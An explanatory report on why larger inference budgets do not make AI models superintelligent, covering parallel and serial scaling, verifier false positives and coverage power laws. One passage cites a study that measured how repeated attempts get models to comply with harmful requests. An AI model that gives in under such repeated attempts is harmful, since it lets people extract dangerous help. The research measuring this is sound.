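# Why very large inference budgets do not make AI models superintelligent at everything

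## What inference compute is, and why it might seem to be enough

Inference compute, also called test-time compute, is the computation an AI model uses while it works on a task. Training compute is the computation developers use beforehand to build the model. A developer pays for training once, but users pay for inference every time, and they can choose to spend a fraction of a cent on one question or a million dollars on another. Spending more gives much better results on some problems but barely helps on others.

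Nearly all the systems at issue are large language models. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a unit of roughly three quarters of an English word. In training, developers adjust the network's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until its predictions fit a huge amount of text. The weights then stay fixed. To answer a question, the model predicts a token, adds it to the text, and predicts the next one from the longer text. The inference budget of a task is the most tokens, money or time that a system may use on it. People often count budgets in tokens because each additional token takes more computation.

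Early chatbots began their answers straight away. A reasoning model first writes a long chain of reasoning, because its developers have trained it to do so by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, and the training procedure strengthens whatever tendencies led to good results. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the reasoning model o1, reports that o1 learned in this way to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones, and change approach when stuck. These habits make a longer chain useful. In an interview, Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who works on reasoning, argued that more thinking time is not enough by itself, since a pigeon that thinks about chess for a thousand years will not get better at it. He doubted that reasoning training would have done much for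 GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its memory and controls when it stops. It has to manage memory because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gave models budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt on its main tests. The study's harness replaced earlier work with a summary whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens. A verifier judges an attempt, and can be unit tests for a program, a proof checker, another model or a person.

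### Ways to spend more on one problem

Serial scaling puts more compute into one continuing line of work, so that later steps can build on earlier ones. Suppose a competition asks for the last three digits of 7²⁰²⁶. A model that answers at once more or less has to guess. With more compute, it can work the answer out. It can start from 7⁴, which is 2,401, and use that to find that 7²⁰ ends in 001, so the endings repeat every 20 powers. Dividing 2026 by 20 leaves 6, and 7⁶ is 117,649, so the answer is 649. Revision is serial too. The model might reread its draft, try the method on a smaller power, find that it took the wrong remainder, and redo the rest.

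Parallel scaling spends the compute on separate attempts, then chooses among the results or combines them. The simplest way to choose is a vote. Suppose 64 copies of the model attempt the problem, 20 answer 649, and the other 44 scatter over many wrong answers. The vote picks 649 even though most copies were wrong. But if a tempting mistake, taking the remainder as 5, leads 30 copies to answer 807, the vote picks 807, and adding another thousand copies is unlikely to change the result. This helps explain why the gain from voting flattens early. *RL for LLMs* (Brown, 2026), lecture slides for a Stanford course, reports that voting raised the score of Minerva, a Google model for mathematics, from 33.6% to 50.3% on the MATH benchmark, and that the gain generally flattens before 100 samples.

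A good verifier makes parallel attempts much more useful. A one-line program can check an answer for the last three digits of 7²⁰²⁶, so one correct attempt in ten thousand would be enough. Success then depends on coverage, the share of tasks on which at least one attempt is correct, whether or not anyone can tell which. In its o1 announcement, OpenAI describes giving a version of o1 extra training in programming and running it on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, whose rules allow 50 submissions per problem. Submitting 50 candidates picked at random would have scored 156 points on average, while picking them with test cases and a learned scoring function scored 213. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the model scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold, and OpenAI's system left all the selection to the contest's grader. Few verifiers are that exact, and most accept some wrong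 attempts, called false positives.

Cooperating agents combine the two forms. One copy of the model looks for the repeating pattern, a second writes a program to test it, a third checks both for errors, and a coordinating copy assembles the answer. This would be unnecessary for a sum about powers of seven, but for a long proof or a large program it lets parts of the work run side by side while their results still feed into later steps.

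The main reason to run copies of a model in parallel is to save time. At an illustrative speed of 100 tokens a second, a single chain of 10 million tokens takes about 28 hours. Ten thousand copies could write the same number of tokens in ten seconds, but none of them could build on what another had found. According to Brown's slides, waiting time eventually becomes the bottleneck for a single chain of thought, while best-of-many and voting methods finish sooner but use compute less efficiently.

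### The case for expecting a large budget to be enough

The idea that enough computation at the time of use can make a program better than every human comes from games. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind published in 2017, was built around a network that estimated from a board position which moves were promising and who was likely to win. By itself, the network played by something like intuition. The full program ran it thousands of times per move to search through moves and countermoves. In his slides, Brown uses the gap between the bare network and the full, superhuman program as his example of scaling inference compute. He came to the subject through poker, where a program he helped to build lost an 80,000-hand match against professionals in 2015. Much of what his later, superhuman programs added was planning during play.

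In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured the trade-off between training and search in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a rhombic board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 snapshots during training, and played the snapshots against each other to give each an Elo rating, which is used in chess to estimate the odds of one player beating another. Training used a search of 64 positions per move. Jones then varied the search at play time from 1 position to 512, and larger searches made the same network considerably stronger.

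On the 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute let a player reach the same rating with about one-fifteenth of the search. A player with a tenth of the training can therefore catch up by searching about 15 times as much, and one with a hundredth of the training needs about 225 times as much (15 × 15), if the relation holds that far. Jones had expected the same improvement to take much less compute at test time than in training, and was surprised that the two substituted for each other so evenly. Jones suggests this is because search has to find a good move for only one position, while training has to improve play across all of them.

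The Hex result supports only limited conclusions because it covers a range of 1 to 512 positions, which is less than three orders of magnitude. The benefit of search for any one snapshot also followed an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and flat at the end.

Inference compute can also substitute for training compute in language models, though at a somewhat worse rate. Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* estimated that 10 to 100 times more inference compute could replace about 10 times more training compute on most language tasks, except those that need specific factual knowledge. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that replacing a tenfold increase in training compute takes about 25 times more inference compute. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests that, at such rates, a model trained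 with 10²⁴ operations and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute could perform like a model trained with 10²⁷. If that kept working, a large enough inference budget could make a current model perform like one several generations later.

Adding inference compute may not keep improving results. Even according to the Forethought essay, many techniques reach a plateau, where more compute brings little or no further gain. MIRI found plateaus among the models from every release period it examined, and models with more training compute scored higher at any inference budget.

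Much of the popular hope goes back to two charts that OpenAI published with o1 in September 2024. They show o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students, rising steadily with training compute in one and test-time compute in the other. The compute axes are logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies the compute used. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model without o1's training, solved 12% of the problems. o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. According to ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmarks, a new narrative soon emerged that scaling up test-time compute would lead all the way to artificial general intelligence.

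Brown has given the most careful version of the optimistic argument. In the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown argues that a single benchmark score hides what a model can do, because the score depends on how much compute the tester allowed. Brown therefore wants testers to publish a curve of performance against compute. According to the Stanford slides, this is urgent because safety evaluations typically spend less than $100, while a determined state could easily spend $10 million. The slides also show that the time models spend on a task has grown quickly, from seconds for o1 to minutes for its successor o3, hours for the model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and days or weeks for current harnesses.

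This seems right as an argument about measurement. If a curve is still rising at the last point tested, the score there is only a lower bound. METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, similarly says that a score at one fixed budget gives you most of what you need if performance levels off early, and less if it keeps climbing. But a rising curve does not show how far it will rise, or whether other tasks have a similar curve. The AI Security Institute (AISI) explains the smooth climb by saying that each larger budget reaches another set of tasks with higher compute requirements, but it had checked this only on software engineering and hacking tasks. Its explanation does not imply that every task can be solved with enough compute.

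Brown's larger hope is that billions of AI systems might build a civilisation of their own. He told Latent Space that people today have much the same brains as cavemen had, and that the difference comes from thousands of years in which billions of humans cooperated, competed, and passed on what they learned. He compares today's AI systems to the cavemen. But human civilisation also developed by trying things in the physical world, which can only be done at the speed the world runs. Brown acknowledges that longer thinking costs more and takes more time, which slows experiments on it. Finding out whether a drug extends human life also requires a long wait. He calls this perhaps the strongest argument for slow progress.

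### What board games have that most work lacks

Search in Hex depends on exact rules, a fast simulator and a clear winner. Because the rules are exact, the program can work out what the board will look like after any move. Simulating a game takes very little compute, and Jones played about 700 million evaluation games at roughly a thousand a second on one graphics card. Because there is always a clear winner, every finished line of play has an indisputable result.

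Jones mentions a toy model that shows how much the last of these matters. An agent with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the time. The odds are the same in a game where each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number wins, because the player with twice the compute makes two thirds of the draws. Jones treats the match as a coincidence until someone finds it in other games. But extra draws help in the toy model only because anyone can see which number is highest. If the numbers were hidden, a player with a thousand draws would have no way to pick out the best one.

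Some intellectual work has all three properties. A formal proof has exact rules, a computer can check it, and it either passes or fails. Software with thorough tests comes close. These are easy-to-verify tasks, on which the system can check its own progress reliably and with little compute while it works. A choice between two research programmes has none of the three properties, and it may take years to learn which was better.

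The game programs also became strong through repeated retraining. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero's network to imitate the choices that the network and search made together, ran the search again with the improved network, and repeated the cycle many times. A customer who buys more inference for a finished language model gets the search without the retraining. Self-play also does not transfer easily to other tasks. Brown explained to Latent Space that in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, programs that learn by playing themselves converge on a strategy that no opponent can expect to beat. Outside such games, that guarantee stops being useful, and the same kind of self-play in mathematics would produce very strange behaviour.

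### Two claims to keep apart

The weaker claim is that gains from inference compute are uneven across tasks. OpenAI's results for o1 suggested this. Taking a vote among 64 attempts added about nine percentage points on AIME but less than one on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, where the score rose from 77.3% to 78.0%. Voting is a crude method, so this alone proves little. But McFadyen and colleagues used longer attempts and repeated submissions on much newer models, and they also called the gains "highly benchmark-dependent".

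The stronger claim is that no affordable budget would let today's models replace human researchers. The claim is limited to affordable budgets because, with unlimited compute and a perfect proof checker, a program that typed at random would eventually produce every proof. Replacing researchers would also require more than solving problems that someone else has set. It would require research judgement, often called taste, which is the ability to choose good questions, experiments and interpretations when no quick test shows which is best.

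Both claims differ slightly from the claim that a large budget falls short of superintelligence. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses the most capable people in almost every area, from social skills and wisdom to creative work in science. This report uses a slightly less demanding definition, under which a system is superintelligent across the board if it is better than the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. The weaker claim does not rule that out, since a model might gain far more in mathematics than in history and still surpass everyone in both. The stronger claim does rule it out for today's models at any affordable budget, because a system that cannot replace ordinary researchers is not better than the best of them, and nearly every intellectual field involves research.

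## How imperfect verifiers limit repeated attempts

The simplest way to spend a large inference budget is to make many separate attempts at the same task. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened in the others. Each attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, and all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds, which is the coverage on that task, is

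coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a task with probability p on each attempt needs about 1/p attempts to have a good chance of solving it. With p = 0.001, a thousand attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success and three thousand give 95%, so a modest budget is enough. With p = one in a billion, a million attempts give only a 0.1% chance. A hundred failed attempts are not enough to tell these two cases apart.

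### Why failures fall slowly across many tasks

Much of the early enthusiasm for repeated attempts came from *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), which found that coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, kept rising as the number of attempts grew 10,000-fold. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems that users reported in open-source software, the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt per problem and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Across tasks and models, each tenfold increase in attempts often cut failures by about the same factor, a pattern known as a power law.

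This is odd, because failures on any single task fall much faster than that. At p = 0.001, going from 1,000 attempts to 10,000 cuts the chance of failure from 37% to about 0.005%. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, attributed the difference to the mix of easy and hard tasks. For example, half the tasks on a benchmark might have p = 1/10, a quarter p = 1/100, an eighth p = 1/1,000, and so on. A few dozen attempts solve nearly all the tasks at 1/10, and a few hundred solve nearly all those at 1/100. Each tenfold increase in attempts solves roughly one more group, and because each group is half of the tasks that remained, failures halve each time.

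The same thing happens if p varies smoothly. A common choice is a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose density is proportional to pᵅ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵝ⁻¹. A smaller α means more tasks have p close to 0. The average failure rate after k attempts is the density multiplied by (1 − p)ᵏ and added up over all values of p. Multiplying by (1 − p)ᵏ only replaces β with β + k, so the average is B(α, β + k) / B(α, β), where B is the constant each density is divided by to make it add up to one. For large k this is proportional to k⁻ᵅ. If α = 0.3, ten times the attempts multiplies failures by 10 to the power −0.3, which is almost exactly a half, and cutting failures to a tenth takes about 2,000 times the attempts.

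Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions the average failure rate follows a power law only if the density of p near zero is itself a power law. Their result strictly concerns the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which is nearly the same as the failure rate once failures are rare. They checked this on 128 problems from the MATH benchmark and on 159 harmful requests, where each attempt was a try at getting a model to comply. On each individual problem, the failure rate fell exponentially, as the formula predicts, while the average failure rate mostly followed a power law. The exception was Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, whose average failure rate fell faster than any power law. It complied with every request within the budget, so it lacked the many nearly impossible cases that would have slowed the fall in the average.

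All of this assumes that every task has some chance of success. If a share q of tasks has p = 0, the average failure rate cannot fall below q. Finitely many attempts cannot distinguish these tasks from very hard ones, since 10,000 failures in a row only show that p is probably below about 3 in 10,000. A smooth coverage curve is therefore weak evidence about the tasks still unsolved at its end.

Repeated attempts also help less than average scores suggest because some problems are much harder than others. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, October 2026), a paper on how to divide an inference budget, gives an example from 128 MATH problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved the average problem 27% of the time. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts would have given 96% coverage, but they gave only 61% because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. Adding a second model, Gemma-7B,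 raised coverage by only 1.6 points, compared with about 5 if the two models had failed independently, because Gemma-7B tended to fail on the same problems. Even a large and varied collection of systems can have failures in common. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 software problems, including 26 that none of the 175 systems submitted by developers had solved.

### Picking out the correct answer

Coverage counts a task as solved even when nobody can tell which attempt solved it. A system that has to hand in one answer needs two things to go right, and its chance of success is

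success = coverage × probability of choosing correctly, given that a correct attempt exists

More attempts raise coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, but may not raise the probability of choosing a correct answer. On the MATH problems, coverage for Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 98% with enough attempts, while Iyengar found that the accuracy of a majority vote over the same attempts stayed near 43%. The vote chose correctly on fewer than half of the problems for which the model had produced a correct answer.

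Majority voting has this problem because it measures how often the model gives each answer. As the number of attempts grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the model gives it. A large vote therefore picks the model's most likely answer, even when that is a tempting mistake, as 807 was for the last three digits of 7²⁰²⁶. On such a task, a vote among three attempts may be right by luck, but a vote among ten thousand almost never will be. Average accuracy over a mix of easy and hard tasks can even rise at first and then fall as attempts are added.

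*Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proved that the accuracy of majority voting converges to a limit that depends only on the model's distribution of answers. For a set of tasks without ties, that limit is the share of tasks on which the correct answer is the model's most common answer. The paper proved that accuracy also converges to a limit under weighted voting, where a reward model (a model trained to score answers) gives some votes more weight than others. This limit is higher if the reward model gives correct solutions higher scores on average. In the experiments of *Large Language Monkeys*, voting and reward models both plateaued beyond several hundred attempts. Voting also needs answers that can match exactly, as numbers do, so it may not work for long programs, since even a thousand of them may all be different.

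### The ceiling that false positives impose

A verifier that judges each answer separately avoids the need for agreement. Suppose it passes every correct answer, passes a share f of the wrong ones, and the system hands in the first answer that passes. Out of all attempts, a share p are correct and pass, while a share (1 − p)f are wrong and pass. The probability that an accepted answer is correct is therefore

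p / (p + (1 − p)f)

This formula does not depend on the number of attempts. More attempts make it more likely that some answer passes, but they do not change the share of passing answers that are correct. With f = 5%, that share is 90% when p = 0.3 and 17% when p = 0.01.

For p = 0.01 and f = 5%, the gap between coverage and success opens like this:

| Attempts | Coverage | Chance that the answer handed in is correct |
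|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 8% |
| 100 | 63% | 17% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 17% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 17% |

For the first ten attempts, the flawed verifier does almost as well as a perfect one. Iyengar shows that, in general, the loss from false positives is never more than the number of attempts times f, so an error rate of one in a million does little harm for the first few thousand attempts. Early results can therefore be a misleading guide to later ones. When Iyengar simulated a verifier that accepted some wrong answers and fitted a power law to small runs, the power law kept predicting growth. Its forecasts for budgets up to 8,192 attempts were off by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.9 for a forecast that accounted for the verifier's errors.

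Harder tasks need more accurate verifiers. If p is the chance that an attempt is right and f is the share of wrong answers the verifier accepts, then f must be no more than about p/9 for 90% of accepted answers to be right. At p = 0.01, the verifier can accept at most one in 900 wrong answers, and at p = one in a million, at most one in nine million. Large budgets are useful mainly when p is small, and on those tasks even a good verifier accepts more wrong answers than right ones.

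The formula assumes that attempts are independent, that p and f are fixed for a given task, and that the system has no further way to choose among the answers that pass. Because it assumes independence, it does not cover serial scaling, where a later attempt can build on an earlier one. If the verifier also rejects some correct answers, the ceiling is lower, because p in the formula becomes p times the share of correct answers that pass. For a set of tasks, one has to calculate the ceiling for each task and average the results, because a single average f can hide a few tasks with very weak checks.

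### What happens with real tests

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured the ceiling on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each task comes with a few unit tests, and other researchers had already published much more thorough ones. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the verifier and the thorough tests as the truth. They drew at least 200 attempts per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, then counted how many of the programs that passed the original tests failed the thorough ones. One such program was meant to return the positive numbers in a list but also rounded them down to integers. It passed the original tests because they contained only integers.

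Among programs that passed the tests, those written by weaker models were wrong more often, and the relationship was nearly linear across several model families. In many cases, a weaker model with an infinite budget could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, a much stronger model at the time. Poor tests on some tasks caused most of the effect. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks, fewer than 90% of the programs that passed were correct.

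Iyengar measured a different quantity on the same data, so the result looks like the opposite pattern. Iyengar measured f, the share of wrong programs that pass, which rose with the model's strength, from 1.5% for the small model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, presumably because a strong model's mistakes are subtler. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, which also depends on how many wrong programs there are to begin with. For example, a model with p = 0.9 and f = 31% would have a ceiling of 97%, while one with p = 0.1 and f = 1.5% would have a ceiling of 88%.

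Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong answer does damage. They gave a correct program a value of 1, subtracted between 0 and 8 for a wrong program that passed, and scored a task at 0 if nothing passed. They treated computation as free. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the value of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted. When the penalty was high enough, it was best to make no attempts.

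Extra attempts can do harm even when each attempt is as good as the last, because repeated rejection is evidence that the task is hard. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on figures from Llama 3.1 8B. They treat 58% of tasks as easy, with an 87% chance that any one attempt is correct, and 42% as hard, with a 13% chance. The tests pass a quarter of the wrong programs. After one rejection, the chance that the task is hard rises from 42% to 83%, and after two it is 97%. On a hard task, only 37% of the programs that pass are correct. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the expected benefit of a second attempt is still positive, but that of a third is negative.

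These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier and human-written tests for short functions, so their numbers should not be applied to current systems working on large programs. The best number of attempts also varied between models, for reasons that Stroebl and colleagues could not find. With the Code Llama models, false positives increased slowly, and it was worth making many more attempts when a false positive did little harm. The ceiling exists for any model and task whenever p is below 1 and f is above zero.

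Some test suites come close to f = 0. In Iyengar's data on CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, the public tests rarely accepted wrong programs. Success was still rising at the largest budgets compared, but it reached only about 15% because the models never solved most of the problems, so a better verifier would have made little difference.

### Spending compute on the verifier too

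The verifier can also have a larger budget, which would help greatly if its errors were independent from one check to the next. In the case with p = 0.01 and f = 5%, requiring an answer to pass three independent checks would let a wrong answer through only once in 8,000 times (0.05³) and raise the ceiling from 17% to 99%.

In practice, verifiers tend to accept the same wrong answers every time. Iyengar studied eight language models as judges of answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and found that a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six judges. Taking the majority of nine judgements per answer instead of one raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct answers, but also from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. The success rate changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points.

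The result was different on GPQA's science questions. A majority vote of nine judgements accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than a single judgement did, and slightly more correct ones. Success rose by 1.2 points with 4 candidate answers per question, 3.3 points with 16, and 4.8 points with 64. Majority voting makes the more likely verdict on an answer even more likely. If each judgement has a 30% chance of accepting a wrong answer, a majority of many judgements will nearly always reject it, and if the chance is 70%, they will nearly always accept it. The same effect helps correct answers, so extra checks raise the ceiling on a given task exactly when they multiply the acceptance rate of correct answers by more than that of wrong ones.

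Letting one check run longer seems to be a better use of the budget, at least for proofs. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had three leading models of 2025 write solutions to 80 recent problems from mathematical olympiads and similar contests. Mathematicians then spent more than 500 hours marking all 1,860 steps in a final set of 200 solutions. A step counted as correct only if it was true and properly justified. Pandit and colleagues asked 29 models to mark the same steps and scored each model on a balance of two rates: the share of correct steps it accepted and the share of wrong steps it caught. A model that accepts every step scores zero.

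Raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased the score of gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, from 61.5 to 74.6, and that of the smaller gpt-oss-20B from 59.7 to 70.9. GPT-5, the best verifier in the study, improved by about 12% in relative terms. Majority votes among 4 to 16 short checks by gpt-oss-20B did hardly better than one short check. Pandit and colleagues suggest that a verifier has to work through a proof step by step, so thinking longer about each step helps more than making several quick checks. But they tested parallel checks with only one model, at its lowest effort, and the GPQA results are a reason not to generalise from that.

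The weaker verifiers in Hard2Verify consistently failed by accepting nearly every step. One verifier approved a step that claimed a result for all inputs after proving it for only one. The three models that wrote the solutions were usually better at judging their own steps than at getting them right, so a verifier may not have to be as strong as the model whose work it checks. On whole solutions, GPT-5's two rates averaged about 90%. Even so, a verifier that passes 90% of correct proofs and 10% of flawed ones would limit a model with p = 0.01 to a ceiling of about 8%. Later models are surely better judges, but to reach a 90% ceiling on such problems, they would have to pass no more than about one flawed proof in a thousand.

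### Checking each action before it happens

A verifier can also judge single steps, which is useful for agents because their mistakes may be hard to undo. *Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested this on an agent that types commands into a computer and runs on a small model, TMAX-9B. At each step, the model proposed several commands, a verifier chose one, and the harness ran only that one. Without a verifier, the agent completed 50.0% of its runs on the TerminalBench-Lite benchmark.

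When GPT-5.6 Sol, a far stronger model from OpenAI, chose which of TMAX-9B's candidate commands to run, the success rate rose to 64.6% with four candidates per step and 68.0% with eight. GPT-5.6 Sol could only pick from the list, so TMAX-9B must have been proposing good commands that it would not otherwise have run. When TMAX-9B made the choice itself, the success rate was 49.3% with four candidates and 51.0% with eight, so the extra candidates helped very little without a verifier that could recognise the good ones.

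Some of the loss came from how the verifier chose candidates. Kang and colleagues got 54.8% when TMAX-9B compared eight candidates two at a time. This took 28 comparisons per step and about 126,000 verifier tokens per run, compared with 600 for picking from a list. Training a copy of TMAX-9B to imitate GPT-5.6 Sol's comparisons raised the result to 57.1%. Lack of knowledge contributed substantially to the remaining gap. In a later analysis, about two thirds of the trained verifier's clear errors involved what a command would do or whether it could run in the machine's current state. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. TMAX-9B did slightly better when it chose without writing out its reasoning, though smaller and larger models in the same family did worse that way.

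The improvement from 50% to 68%, which people sometimes mean by "scaling the verifier", came from adding a stronger model. When only the original model was used, comparing candidates in pairs gained less than 5 of those 18 percentage points. A lab that already uses its best model has no stronger one to add.

Small errors can also build up when a verifier checks an answer step by step. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) analysed a method that writes an answer piece by piece and uses a verifier's estimate of the chance of success to choose each piece. In one of their examples, the verifier slightly overrates one of two equally good options at every step. The bias in the finished answers grows with the square root of the number of steps, until the method fails completely at its goal of sampling good answers in the right proportions. Rohatgi and colleagues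 proved that a method which sometimes deletes its latest pieces and tries again can avoid this growth for a broad class of verifier errors, provided that the finished answer can be judged reliably.

### Dividing the budget, and training on the results

Since the best mix depends on the task, Iyengar proposes a method called SPLIT that chooses it from measurements. SPLIT starts with a small trial on tasks whose answers are known, which it uses to estimate how p varies between tasks, how often the verifier errs, and how much those errors repeat. It then chooses how many attempts to make, which models to use, and how much checking to do. On new tasks, its results came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Each simple rule, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one case.

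Checking as much as possible was never the best policy, and it can be worse than not checking. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent that made one attempt per problem succeeded 32.5% of the time. Discarding the attempts that a language-model verifier rejected reduced this to 25.1%, because some of them were correct and there were no other attempts to replace them. A strict verifier became useful when there were more attempts to choose from. A planner like SPLIT helps a user get close to the best performance that a given set of models and verifiers allows, but it does not raise that limit.

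Verifiers also affect what a model learns before anyone gives it a large budget. Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, compared two ways to train a model to use long answers: copying successful solutions, or learning from marks on its own attempts. They proved that learning from marks works better when the model's attempts vary enough and it has a fair chance of doing better than its own average. As the token budget and the training data grow together, the advantage grows at least as fast as the square root of the budget, on a measure that rewards reaching a correct solution early. Their result does not cover false positives, but Stroebl and colleagues point out that if developers use a flawed verifier to select training examples, the model also learns from the wrong answers that pass.

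### Where a proof checker removes the ceiling

Barring bugs, a program that checks formal proofs never accepts an invalid one, so f = 0, the ceiling formula gives 100% for any p above zero, and success equals coverage. If the checker rejects some valid proofs, perhaps because they take too long to check, the model can usually try again. Reliable checking is also why o1 could make good use of 10,000 submissions at the informatics olympiad, where the contest's own grader determined which ones counted.

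A perfect checker does not increase p. If a model would find a proof once in a billion attempts, a million attempts will almost certainly fail, although the checker will let the user know that they failed.

The proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement. Somebody still has to judge whether that statement says what the user meant, and that person is a fallible verifier. Fermat's last theorem, for example, says that no three positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. If the person writing the formal version forgets to exclude zero, then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample, and the checker will correctly accept it as a refutation of the formal statement, though it has no bearing on Fermat's theorem. A large search makes such a mistake more likely to matter, because a badly written statement is often far easier to settle than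 the intended one, and a system that tries millions of proofs will tend to find the easy solution. The same problem arises when someone proves that a program meets its specification but the specification leaves out something users need.

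## Long reasoning in theory: errors, missing facts and experiments

Unlike separate attempts, serial scaling lets a model build on its earlier results and correct its mistakes. In theory, this lets it solve problems that it could not solve by answering immediately. How much a real model gains depends on how many of its errors it fails to catch, and a longer chain does not help if the answer depends on something nobody has measured.

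### What written steps make possible

Nearly all language models are transformers, a type of network that passes text through a fixed number of layers to predict the next token. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel, so a transformer can do a lot of work at once. But the number of layers limits how many operations it can do in a row, and that limit is the same for hard questions as for easy ones.

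Iterated squaring is a task where writing down intermediate results helps a transformer. The task is to square a number, keep only the remainder after dividing by some large number N, and repeat this with each new remainder a million times. Each squaring needs the previous result, and no shortcut is known for someone who cannot factorise N. A transformer with a hundred layers has no known way to do all this in one pass. If it writes down each remainder, it only has to do one squaring at a time, and it can use all its layers again for every new token.

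According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, nearly all known results place the problems that transformers can solve without writing out steps in a class called TC⁰. This class contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of components that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Most experts believe iterated squaring lies outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it.

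Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed how the number of written steps affects which problems a transformer can solve. For an input of n tokens, a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of n adds little. If the number of steps is proportional to n, a transformer can recognise any pattern that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can check. If it can grow as a power of n, such as n² or n³, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that transformers that store numbers at a fixed precision can use T written steps to solve any problem that a logic circuit with T components can. In their experiments, writing out steps greatly improved accuracy on iterated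 squaring, especially for networks with few layers.

Transformers can solve more problems when they are allowed more reasoning steps. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that this holds even when the limit on steps rises to a slightly higher power of n, the input's length. For example, some problems need more than n² steps but no more than about n²·⁰². The proof starts from the known fact that transformers and ordinary computers can simulate each other with a moderate slowdown. Computers can provably solve more problems when they have more time, so transformers can too, but this argument only separates limits that are far apart, such as n and n⁹. Le and colleagues separated closer limits by padding the input with dummy symbols. Padding makes the input longer while the work stays the same, so a given number of steps becomes a smaller power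 of the input's length. If transformers could solve exactly the same problems under two nearby limits, repeated padding would extend that equality to limits as far apart as n and n⁹, which the earlier argument rules out.

These theorems describe what a transformer can do with the right weights. The proofs set the weights by hand so that the network imitates a computer without making mistakes, writing down the computer's state as it goes. A real model gets its weights from training, which may never find such a procedure, or may find one that works only on inputs like those in the training data. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that a transformer cannot learn what it cannot express, but that training may not teach it everything it can express.

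### How errors add up over a long task

Suppose each step of a task has a 1% chance of a fatal error, whatever happened in the other steps. The chance of getting through 500 steps is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%. Now suppose the model catches and repairs 99% of its errors before they do any harm. Only one step in 10,000 then contains a fatal error, and the chance of success is 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or 95%. In general, if a step goes wrong with probability e and the model repairs a share c of its errors, then

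chance of completing n steps = (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates how long a task a model can complete at a given accuracy per step. If the model gets each step right with probability p, its success rate falls to s after ln s / ln p steps. The success rate falls to 50% after 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9%, and 6,931 at 99.99%. Gains that look tiny on a single-step test can therefore let a model complete much longer tasks.

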